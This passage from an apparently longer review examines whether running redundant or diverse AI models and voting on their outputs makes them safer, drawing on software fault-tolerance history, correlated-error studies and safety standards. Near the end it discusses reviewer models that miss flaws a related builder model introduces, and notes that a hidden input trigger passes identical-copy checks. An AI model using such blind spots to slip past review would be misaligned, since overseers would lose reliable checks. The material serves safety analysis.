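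With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical. On MATH-500, for example, the chance rose from 38 to 51 percent for the smaller model. That makes a wrong answer harder to outvote. But the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average, so there were far fewer problems on which a shared wrong answer could win the vote. The rise in identical errors doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier bias–variance study, in which errors were less consistent when reasoning was longer. That study compared shorter with longer reasoning, while Althoubi compares reasoning with none.

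Across a wider set of eight models, a vote among eight answers from the same model removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, whether or not the model reasoned. On the four other tests, it removed 16 percent of errors for reasoning models and 9 percent for the others. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test reliably beat a plain majority vote.

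#### Right answers that lose the vote

When the vote is wrong, the right answer is often missing from the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 answers per problem from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The majority vote was right 78.4 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge could have raised accuracy only to 87.7 percent.

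They then asked the same model for eight more answers and changed the result only if enough of them agreed on a different one. The result rarely changed when the threshold was five or six, and never when it was seven or eight. The new answers usually confirmed the original. When the original was wrong, they mostly failed to agree on any alternative.

When the right answer is outvoted, examining the reasoning can help. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, trained a model to compare lines of reasoning at the point where they diverge, without treating popularity as evidence. The model beat majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average. On school mathematics problems where only a minority had the right answer, it chose that answer 65 percent of the time. The experiments used small, older models, and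 the method depends on the auditing model not sharing the majority's mistake.

### Whether rewording the question helps

If a model fails because of how a question is phrased, copies that all receive the same wording will fail together. Rewording the question for each copy is a form of data diversity, the method that Ammann and Knight tested on radar software. If the operator draws the wordings at random, the relevant θ(x) for the vote is the failure probability averaged over all the wordings that could be drawn.

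Suppose a model answers a two-choice question wrongly in one of five wordings and correctly in the other four. If the operator happens to use the bad wording for every copy, the vote always fails. If each copy instead gets a random wording, each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and a majority vote among three copies fails 10.4 percent of the time. But if only one of the five wordings works and the operator was already using it for every copy, switching to random wordings raises the vote's failure probability from zero to 89.6 percent.

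*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) makes a similar argument about varied prompts in general. More variety makes it more likely that at least one copy finds the right answer. But a vote among many copies improves only if the right answer becomes the most common one, and variety can also take votes away from it.

Zhang and colleagues varied the layout of their contract questions, but not the wording, by adding other questions to the prompt or reordering the requested answers. On the original 30 questions, a vote among three layouts improved accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points over a single answer. On 93 further questions, the change ranged from −1.02 to +0.36 points. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. On those 93 questions, 42 percent of Sonnet 5's errors and 61 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's came from questions on which the model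 gave the same wrong answer all twelve times, whatever the layout.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) had models label texts using up to ten differently worded prompts with the same meaning, then took a vote. The labels became much more consistent, but the paper warns that this doesn't necessarily make them more correct. In competition mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* gave each copy a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, but this did not help. All the prompt changes together moved the score by no more than about 2 points, while a larger model scored 8 points higher.

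Larger changes to the task have done better. Ma and Zhang had the same models write programs to solve the competition problems. When at least six of eight programs agreed on an answer that differed from the original vote, switching to that answer corrected 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced no new ones.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared twelve different prompts for checking a proof with the best single prompt repeated twelve times. Each of the twelve prompts had the model examine a different aspect of the proof, and together they gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts. Merging all twelve into one long prompt worked only about as well as the basic prompt, so the gain seems to have come from running the checks separately.

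## Different models or programs in place of copies

Voting among copies of one model can't correct a mistake that most copies make. Engineers faced the same limit with ordinary software and responded with design diversity, which means using differently designed units for the same job so that they are less likely to share a fault. An operator of AI models can do the same by replacing some copies with other models. How much this helps depends on how often the designs fail on the same inputs.

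### Dissimilar computers in spacecraft and aircraft

Four identical computers ran the Space Shuttle's primary software, so a single software error could have affected all of them. According to Lala and Harper, the designers therefore added a fifth computer with separately written software. It could continue the ascent or bring the vehicle home safely from any phase of the mission, although the crew had to switch to it by hand. All five computers had the same hardware, so the fifth offered no protection against a hardware design fault.

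The Airbus A320 also uses differently written software, and a second type of computer took over in the overheating incident described earlier.

Boeing's first concept for the 777 went much further, with twelve processors of three types, each type programmed in its own language. By 1994 the designers had reduced this to nine processors and a single language, Ada. They were still considering three compilers, the programs that translate Ada into a processor's own instructions. Three types of processor would protect against a fault like the Pentium's, since a Motorola chip would not contain Intel's faulty table. But if all the processors ran the same Ada program, a mistake in it would affect them all.

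Many designers decide against diversity. Lala and Harper mention jet engine controllers and the US Navy's Seawolf submarine, which have identical hardware and software in every channel.

Diversity is simplest where a system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems from the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs for its wing flaps and slats and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if they disagreed.

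### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a voter combines the outputs. Some advocates hoped that voting would make up for less reliable programs, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. These hopes depended on the programs failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in the mid-1980s.

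Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a carefully checked reference program.

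Most of the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But on some inputs eight programs failed together, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99 percent confidence level.

Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on average 0.004 percent of the time, about 17 times less often than single programs. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 3 × 0.0007² = 0.0000015, or 0.00015 percent, nearly 500 times lower than for single programs.

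#### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not used the method properly. In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), Avižienis describes a process with diversity requirements, rules for isolating the teams and communication protocols. The critics argued that such a process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, where identical faults were rare.

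In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as had happened in Knight and Leveson's own experiment, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the programs. A NASA-led group had tested 20 programs, written by a method similar to the Los Angeles team's, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. In the NASA-led experiment, voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.6 to 0.02 percent.

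Knight and Leveson have the better case on independence, and they claimed only that it failed for their problem. But a better development process may still reduce coincident failures. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment in which better training, a stable specification and cleaner procedures greatly reduced them. Michael Lyu, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, co-authored the 2005 study.

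Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group of three as failed whenever two programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that producing no output is also a failure. Each position is reasonable for some systems. An unstable aircraft needs an output at every moment. A railway can turn its signals red when there is no output, so the published rates may overstate the danger there.

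### Forty-eight programs written by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, which worked through five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

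More than half of these programs (27) made no mistakes on a million inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 inputs expected if the programs had failed independently.

Most of the joint failures came from a single mistake in geometry. The specification required the programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0), but the circle passing through them has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the right answer is yes, but the faulty programs return no.

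The mistake occurred in all three languages and with several of the coding tools. Ron and colleagues compared the failures of the 21 imperfect programs pair by pair. Among pairs produced by the same tool, 65 percent failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was still 55 percent for pairs from different tools, and about the same for pairs in different languages.

#### Where the gain from voting came from

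Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. They regard this as clear evidence for the method.

Much of the fall is due to one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean drops from 387 failures to 173 across the other 47 programs. Two sound programs running alongside it would easily outvote it, but a longer entry test would probably have excluded it too.

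Another 18 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. The published averages are almost exactly what would result if all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three would then fail on those inputs whenever it contained at least two of the 18, as 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups do. The mean number of failures per group would be 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 131, as reported. On these inputs, voting lowers the chance of failure only from 37.5 percent (18 in 48) to 31 percent, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

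Testing would have been a strong alternative to voting here. If a program fails on 419 inputs in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 98 percent chance of exposing it, although the tester has to know the right outputs. None of the programs from Codex failed, so any one of them would have done better than the average group of three.

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', with an average failure rate of 0.039 percent compared with 0.07. But in groups of three they did worse, at 0.013 percent compared with 0.004. The two experiments may have drawn their inputs differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the agents' mistakes were more alike.

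### Groups from one model and groups from several

Ron and colleagues took only one program from each combination of tool, model and language, so their experiment can't show how mixed groups compare with copies of one model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues made this comparison in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles and five samples of each combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and formed groups of three or five from the rest. A group passed a test if most of its programs did, and it solved a problem only if it passed every test.

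They also calculated what fraction of the possible gain each kind of group achieved. Suppose single programs succeed 80 percent of the time, and a group would succeed 90 percent of the time if its programs failed independently. If the group succeeds 84 percent of the time, it has achieved 0.4 of the possible gain.

| Group | Success rate | Fraction of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three programs, one model | 0.92 | 0.27 |
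| Three programs, mixed models | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Five programs, one model | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Five programs, mixed models | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Mixing models therefore made voting considerably more effective, though still less than half as effective as it would have been with independent errors. Mixing languages helped less, raising the fraction for groups of three from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts hardly helped.

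#### Why the one-model groups succeeded more often

The way the groups were formed explains why the success rates seem to favour copying. Strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of programs. Suppose that for one problem a strong model has ten surviving programs and a weak model has four. The strong model's programs can form 120 groups of three and the weak model's only 4, so 97 percent of the one-model groups come from the strong model. All 240 mixed groups contain at least one program from the weak model, and in 60 of them the weak model's programs are the majority.

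The one-model average is therefore mostly an average over strong models. The fraction of possible gain allows for this because it compares each group with its own members. By that measure, each of the twelve models did better in groups of three with other models than with copies of itself.

But an operator needs a high success rate more than an efficient vote. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Adding a weaker model to a strong one introduced new errors as well as chances to correct existing ones.

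#### Different symptoms of the same fault

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs had the same underlying fault, even though the 34 failed in 16 different patterns. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size instead of examining the layout.

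Failures coincided more strongly on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, than on ordinary ones. That matters for safety because designers often add redundancy to cope with unusual conditions. The twelve models were mostly small or older, so current models may behave differently.

### Pairs drawn from large pools

Almeida and colleagues studied far more programs for fewer tasks. They asked 14 models for up to 2,000 programs each on three contest problems, and compared them with thousands of programs that people submitted to a contest website before AI assistance became common. They calculated how often two randomly chosen programs fail on the same test.

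The calculation counts a pair as failed only if both programs fail. This suits a safety system in which either program can trigger a shutdown. It also gives an upper limit on the wrong outputs that would pass a comparator, since two programs can fail with different outputs, which the comparator would catch. But the calculation doesn't describe a system that must choose between two conflicting answers.

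The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program, for pools with a given average failure probability.

| Task and average failure probability | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factovisors, 0.00001 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| 3n + 1, 0.0001 | 168 | 3,340 | 6,340 | 10,000 |

Pairs of AI programs from the same pool, and pairs of human programs from the same pool, did worse than they would have if their failures were independent. Pairing a human program with an AI program usually worked better than either kind of same-pool pair. On the 3n + 1 problem, for each of a large group of inputs, about 43 percent of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5 percent of the programs from commercial models. For some pools, the mixed pairs did even better than they would have with independent failures,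 which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for in theory.

But large improvement ratios can be misleading. One pairing of human programs with those of small open models was 2.9 million times better than the average single program. Almeida and colleagues explain that almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

Ratios also become large when nearly every program in a pool is perfect. With 5,000 tests, a program that fails even one has a failure probability of at least 0.0002. For the pool's average to be 0.0000001, at most one program in 2,000 can be imperfect. If all the imperfect programs failed on the same single test, a pair would still fail 2,000 times less often than a single program, because few pairs would contain two imperfect programs. The actual ratio for human programs at this level was about 1,900.

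Mixing programming languages helped more here than in the other two studies. At an average failure probability of 0.00005, pairing AI programs in C++ and Java on the 3n + 1 problem gave a 44,000-fold improvement, more than the 20,000-fold improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Because the study used only three small tasks, a single type of fault can dominate such a ratio, so the result may not generalise. On the third task, the AI programs failed on almost every test, apparently because they didn't match the required output format, and varying the temperature barely helped.

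### Different models that choose the same wrong answer

Most users ask models for answers, not programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the other set, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent at random.

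After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on more of their joint errors, by 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. The second figure is also adjusted for other features, such as shared architecture. Accuracy had a stronger effect in the first set, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 percentage points more of their joint errors.

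Some of this agreement may come from faulty test questions. If the official answer is wrong, good models will all choose the right option and be marked wrong together. Two models counted as different may also be the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection.

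Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If all the firms used one model, they would reject the same 75 percent. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20 percent of applicants still received no interviews. With independent rankings, only 0.3 percent would have received none (0.75²⁰). Some of the applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all shared rejections were errors, but the result shows that rankings can be far from independent even when firms choose among many models.

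#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

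Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the 15 models averaged 74.6 percent and the vote beat eleven of them, so voting would help someone who had to pick a model blindly. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7 percent, as much influence as the strongest, so the result reflects differences in quality as well as shared errors.

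Some shared failures came from missing information rather than false beliefs. Two of the ten hardest questions required a document that the models had not received, and another concerned a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. Models without this information could not have answered these questions reliably, however many were used.

### How many independent votes fifteen models are worth

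A simple formula estimates how much correlation reduces the value of extra models. Each model scores 1 on a question if it answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The formula assumes that every model's score has the same variance σ² and that any two models' scores have the same correlation ρ.

1. The variance of the average of N results is (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²)/N², because there are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances to add up.
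2. This simplifies to σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.
3. The average of n independent results would have variance σ²/n.

Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For 15 models with ρ = 0.5, n = 15/(1 + 14 × 0.5) = 15/8, or about 1.88. Doubling the number of models to 30 raises n only to 1.94.

| Correlation between models | 3 models | 15 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
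| 0 | 3 | 15 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.95 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

The limit is 1/ρ, as the beta factor limits a redundant pair's improvement to 1/β. Three models with a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than any number with a correlation of 0.5. The formula does not give the accuracy of a vote, whether among different models or repeated runs of one model. It is mainly useful as a warning against treating 15 models that agree as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

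#### An error floor that more models can't lower

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated the error that remains however many models vote. They give each model a hidden score on every question, made up of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. The model is wrong if its score falls below a threshold. With very many equally accurate models, the separate parts cancel out, and the vote is wrong whenever the shared part is bad enough to make each model more likely wrong than right. If each model has accuracy α and the hidden scores of any two have correlation ρ, the remaining error is

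Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This ρ is a correlation between hidden scores, so its values cannot go into the formula for effective votes.

On a set of medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found hidden correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. If every model is wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of models would be wrong about 17 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.75 and about 10 percent of the time with 0.45. Under these assumptions, mixing families removes about half of the errors, compared with about a sixth for combining models from one family.

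The gain in practice was much smaller because the available models were not equally accurate. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on about 17 percent of the medical questions. Five models chosen for both accuracy and diversity were wrong on 16.3 percent, and the five most accurate on 17.0 percent. Choosing models mainly for dissimilarity was no better, because it added weak models early.

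### When a model reviews its own work

Instead of having models vote, an operator can have one model do the work and another review it. Because reviewing is a different task, even a copy of the first model may notice a mistake that it would have made itself. But the copy may also accept a mistake that came from a false belief both models share.

Kim and colleagues measured one form of this bias by using a model's answers to grade other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when they differed from its own.

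A judge model can substantially overstate the accuracy of a model that shares its errors. Suppose the judge is right on 85 percent of questions and the other model on 70 percent, and both are wrong on 12 percent. They are then both right on 67 percent. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of their joint errors, the average that Kim and colleagues found, the judge will credit the model with 67 + 7.2 = 74.2 percent. At 97 percent, the rate for two closely related Llama models, the score would be 78.6 percent, nearly 9 points too high.

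This kind of judge only compares answers. A reviewer that reads the reasoning or runs the code can do better, so the figures do not apply directly to it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure the bias for any pair of builder and reviewer. The tester compares how often the reviewer misses flaws introduced by the builder with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. If the first rate is higher, the builder's and reviewer's failures are correlated.

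For example, suppose a builder model introduces a security flaw in 10 percent of its programs, and the reviewer misses 20 percent of independently planted flaws. If the builder's flaws were no harder to spot, 2 percent of all programs would pass review with a flaw. If the reviewer misses 60 percent of them instead, 6 percent would. The review still catches four in ten flawed programs, but someone who had tested it only with planted flaws would expect it to catch eight.

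Ghanem expects the ratio to be high when builder and reviewer share a model, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. He cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models recognise and favour their own writing. Choosing a reviewer from another company may not be enough. In another study he cites, nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs. At least 62 percent of the programs were vulnerable, and all nine models made broadly the same errors.

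Ordinary tests and program analysers are less likely than a second model to repeat a model's mistakes. If a reviewing model also treated the smallest circle around three points as always passing through all of them, it would approve the faulty interceptor programs. Those programs would fail a test with the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) and a permitted radius of 6, unless whoever wrote the expected answer had made the same mistake.

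## What a claim of added safety has to show

Suppose a developer finds that a model produces a dangerous output with probability q = 0.001. The developer then runs two copies, releases an output only if both agree, and reports that the risk has fallen to q², or one in a million. This claim depends on four premises:

1. In real use, one copy produces a dangerous output with probability q.
2. When one copy fails on an input, the other is no more likely than usual to fail on it.
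3. The comparator notices whenever only one copy is wrong.
4. The system then does something safe.

### The evidence each premise needs

For the first premise, the developer has to specify which faults q includes. The developer can estimate the rate of hardware faults from field records of similar machines. The rate of model errors comes from tests and applies only to inputs similar to the test inputs, so it doesn't predict the error rate on inputs that an attacker has chosen.

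The second premise is reasonable for most hardware faults if the two machines have separate power, cooling and clocks. For the model's own errors, it needs support from measurements on the inputs that matter, because failures may coincide more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones. Separate development does not guarantee independence either. Ashmore and colleagues report that Boeing had separate teams write flight control software for the 7J7, an earlier project. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence.

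A weak comparator undermines the third premise. Suppose the system releases the first copy's output whenever the comparator finds a match, and the comparator misses one difference in a hundred. A dangerous output gets through if both copies fail (0.000001), or if only the first fails and the comparator misses it (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001). The total probability is 0.000011, eleven times the claimed risk.

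Exact replicas are easy to compare because their outputs should match bit for bit. When the designs differ, the comparison has to allow some tolerance. On the Airbus A320, for example, a flight computer counts as failed only if its control and monitoring channels differ by more than a threshold for a set time. Free text from sampled replicas is even harder to compare, because the comparator has to determine whether a difference in wording matters.

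Whether an action is safe depends on what the system controls and how long the problem lasts. Ashmore and colleagues describe a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to keep flying until the computers restarted, and the pilot didn't notice. Restarting worked because the trigger soon passed. An AI agent can usually pause safely before it sends an email, but stopping halfway through moving a database might do more damage than continuing.

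### Three thousand tests or three million

Even the first premise takes a lot of testing. If the true failure probability is p, a series of n independent tests passes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below p at 95 percent confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995 failure-free tests. If the model's failure rate were 0.001 or worse, a series that long would pass at most one time in twenty. If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises to about 4,700.

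Suppose the developer tests each copy 3,000 times, sees no failures, and multiplies the two results to claim a joint rate below 0.000001. Each copy has up to a 5 percent chance of having passed by luck, so the developer should first raise the confidence of each result to 97.5 percent, which takes about 3,700 tests per copy, or 7,400 in total. Testing the joint rate directly would take about three million failure-free tests of the pair. The assumption of independence therefore replaces more than 99 percent of the testing, and the 7,400 tests provide no evidence for it because they produced no failures that could show whether the copies fail together.

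For copies of one model, the second series may not be new evidence. If two exact replicas on sound hardware answer the same 3,000 questions, the second set of answers repeats the first. If the second replica gets 3,000 different questions, the 6,000 tests together support a failure rate below 0.0005 for the model that both replicas share. This is a tighter bound on the failure rate of one copy, but it is still 500 times the joint rate claimed for the pair.

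As the target failure rate falls, direct testing soon becomes impossible. Boeing required the 777's main flight computers to have a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which would take about 30 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. By the end of 1992, nearly five years after the A320 entered service, its whole fleet had flown 1.5 million hours.

### Redundant perception in automated cars

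Makers of automated cars have the same problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled camera images it would take to prove that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's.

German roads had about one death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. In the study's most favourable scenario, the car must be ten times safer than that, faulty perception is allowed to cause half of the remaining deaths, and one image every ten metres is enough. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

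If detection of a road user by either of two networks were enough, and the networks failed independently, testers could check each network against a much weaker target. This would reduce the number of images needed by a factor of 28,712, to about 52 million.

Gottschalk and colleagues then dropped the assumption of independence. Score each network 1 when it fails and 0 when it succeeds, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores. If both networks fail with probability q, the covariance of the scores is ρq(1 − q), so

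P(both fail) = q² + ρq(1 − q) ≈ q² + ρq.

When ρ is much larger than q, the second term dominates, and the pair is only about 1/ρ times better than one network. The beta factor sets the same limit. With a correlation of 0.01, the pair reduces the test data needed by a factor of about 100 instead of 28,712. The factor falls to about 40 if each network needs its own test images and must meet the stricter confidence level, which leaves 37 billion images to label.

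The same formula applies to the developer's two copies, with q = 0.001. If their failures have a correlation of 0.01, the joint failure probability is 0.000011, compared with 0.000001 if they fail independently. Exact replicas have a correlation of 1 for the model's own errors, so their joint probability of such an error is 0.001, the same as for one copy.

Testing whether the correlation between the copies' failures is low enough would take almost as many inputs as the direct test. The correlation, ρ, would have to be about as small as q. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of inputs, so showing that ρ is below 0.001 takes about (1.645/0.001)², or 2.7 million inputs. This approximation is rough for such rare events, but counting joint failures leads to much the same conclusion, since two independent copies would fail together on only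 about three of those 2.7 million inputs.

#### Attempts to make the networks differ

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between the errors of small networks that classify images. On handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 for two networks trained on the same data. Training them on separate data lowered it to 0.58, while changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference.

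Gottschalk and colleagues then penalised the networks during training for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 percent. A mild penalty instead raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. In another experiment, five networks received different views of three-dimensional digits, and the average correlation was about 0.25. The team estimated from the lowest correlations it found that redundancy could reduce the test data needed at most tenfold.

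These were simple tasks, and the different viewing angles only imitated different sensors, so a real camera and radar might fail together less often. But the language-model experiments described earlier also found that errors were far from independent, even between models from different companies.

If testing can't establish independence at these rates, the argument for it has to be based on how the system is built. Hardware engineers can cite separate power supplies and isolated circuits, but identical AI replicas share the same weights, so there is no comparable argument for errors that come from those weights.

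### What safety standards credit

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has separate rules for random and systematic failures. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, explains that engineers can calculate a rate for random hardware failures because parts fail at predictable rates, though at unpredictable times. The standard has no such calculation for systematic failures, which result from design faults.

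Reeve's sample data sheet for a position sensor lists a rate of 2.1 dangerous undetected hardware failures per million hours, but only a grade, SC 2, for systematic faults. These grades of systematic capability run from 1 to 4, corresponding to the standard's four safety levels. They indicate how confident one can be, based on the development process, that systematic faults are under control.

A systematic fault has a failure rate once someone specifies how often each input occurs, and the per-input probabilities in earlier sections are estimates of this kind. But the rate changes when the mix of inputs changes, which is a good reason not to treat it like the rate at which a component wears out.

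Combining redundant elements can raise the grade by at most one, however many elements there are. In one of Reeve's examples, three elements have a hardware arrangement good enough for safety level 4, but their lowest grade is SC 2. Redundancy raises this to SC 3, so the subsystem qualifies only for safety level 3.

Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity* quotes a condition for even that one level. A systematic fault in one element must not cause a failure unless it combines with a second systematic fault in another element, and a common-cause analysis must show that the elements are sufficiently independent. Two copies of a model don't meet this condition if a single training flaw can make both fail.

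A safety claim can count identical channels as protection against random hardware faults. An annex to IEC (2010) gives a method for calculating how much hardware-related common causes reduce this benefit.

#### New rules for AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next one. The final draft of the software part was up for formal approval in June 2026, according to IEC. IEC's draft of the definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for classes of AI technology and levels of independence.

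Roughly, class I is AI that engineers can develop and check with existing safety methods, and class II is AI that needs further methods. Under draft text from BSI, the British standards body, the new edition applies directly to class I, but applies to class II only together with the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440.

That document succeeds ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. The report covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The third arrangement is a strong form of diversity because a mechanical limit or a short conventional program doesn't have the model's training flaws.

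DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of TS 22440 as setting requirements to be used alongside existing safety standards, so the IEC 61508 limit on redundant elements would presumably still apply. In April 2026 ISO/IEC had only just finished collecting comments on a draft of the part with worked examples. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

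Earning a grade for a learned model will be difficult, however many copies run. Reeve lists a correct and comprehensive specification first among the defences against systematic failures. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) includes specifying what a learned component should do among its seven main challenges.

#### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Aviation and nuclear guidance gives some credit for using different programs but does not quantify it. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the aviation software standard DO-178C treats dissimilar programs as extra protection on top of careful development, because it is usually impossible to measure how dissimilar they are. Airbus took the same approach with the A320, developing all four programs in its flight computers to the strictest standard of the time and not using their differences to justify less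 work on any of them.

In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that one software design error could disable redundant safety channels together, and that plants might therefore need some form of diversity. It added that several programs written from the same requirements may not fail independently. An international group of nuclear regulators wrote in 2022 that choosing ways to make programs differ still relies on engineering judgement, with limited support from research. None of this guidance treats identical copies of a program as protection against that program's own design faults.

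### The advice to duplicate AI components

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) recommends something close to the developer's two copies. Its design patterns are drawn from 205 academic works and 69 industry sources. In the pattern called homogeneous redundancy, several identical AI components do the same task, and the system accepts a result only if they agree. A user or operator can review any results on which the components disagree.

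The pattern has two stated purposes. One is to guard against a component that is highly uncertain and may make unethical decisions, and the other is to guard against hardware that produces malicious data. It works much better for some faults than for others:

| Fault | Effect of requiring identical components to agree |
|---|---|
| Hardware fault in one machine | Stops the wrong output, if sound copies always match |
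| Malicious hardware in one machine | Stops it, unless the other machine has the same hardware |
| Overheating or another shared physical cause | Depends on how well the machines are separated |
| Model error that varies between runs | Stops many, if the copies sample separately |
| Model error that recurs on every run | Lets it through |
| Hidden trigger in the input | Lets it through, if the trigger works reliably |

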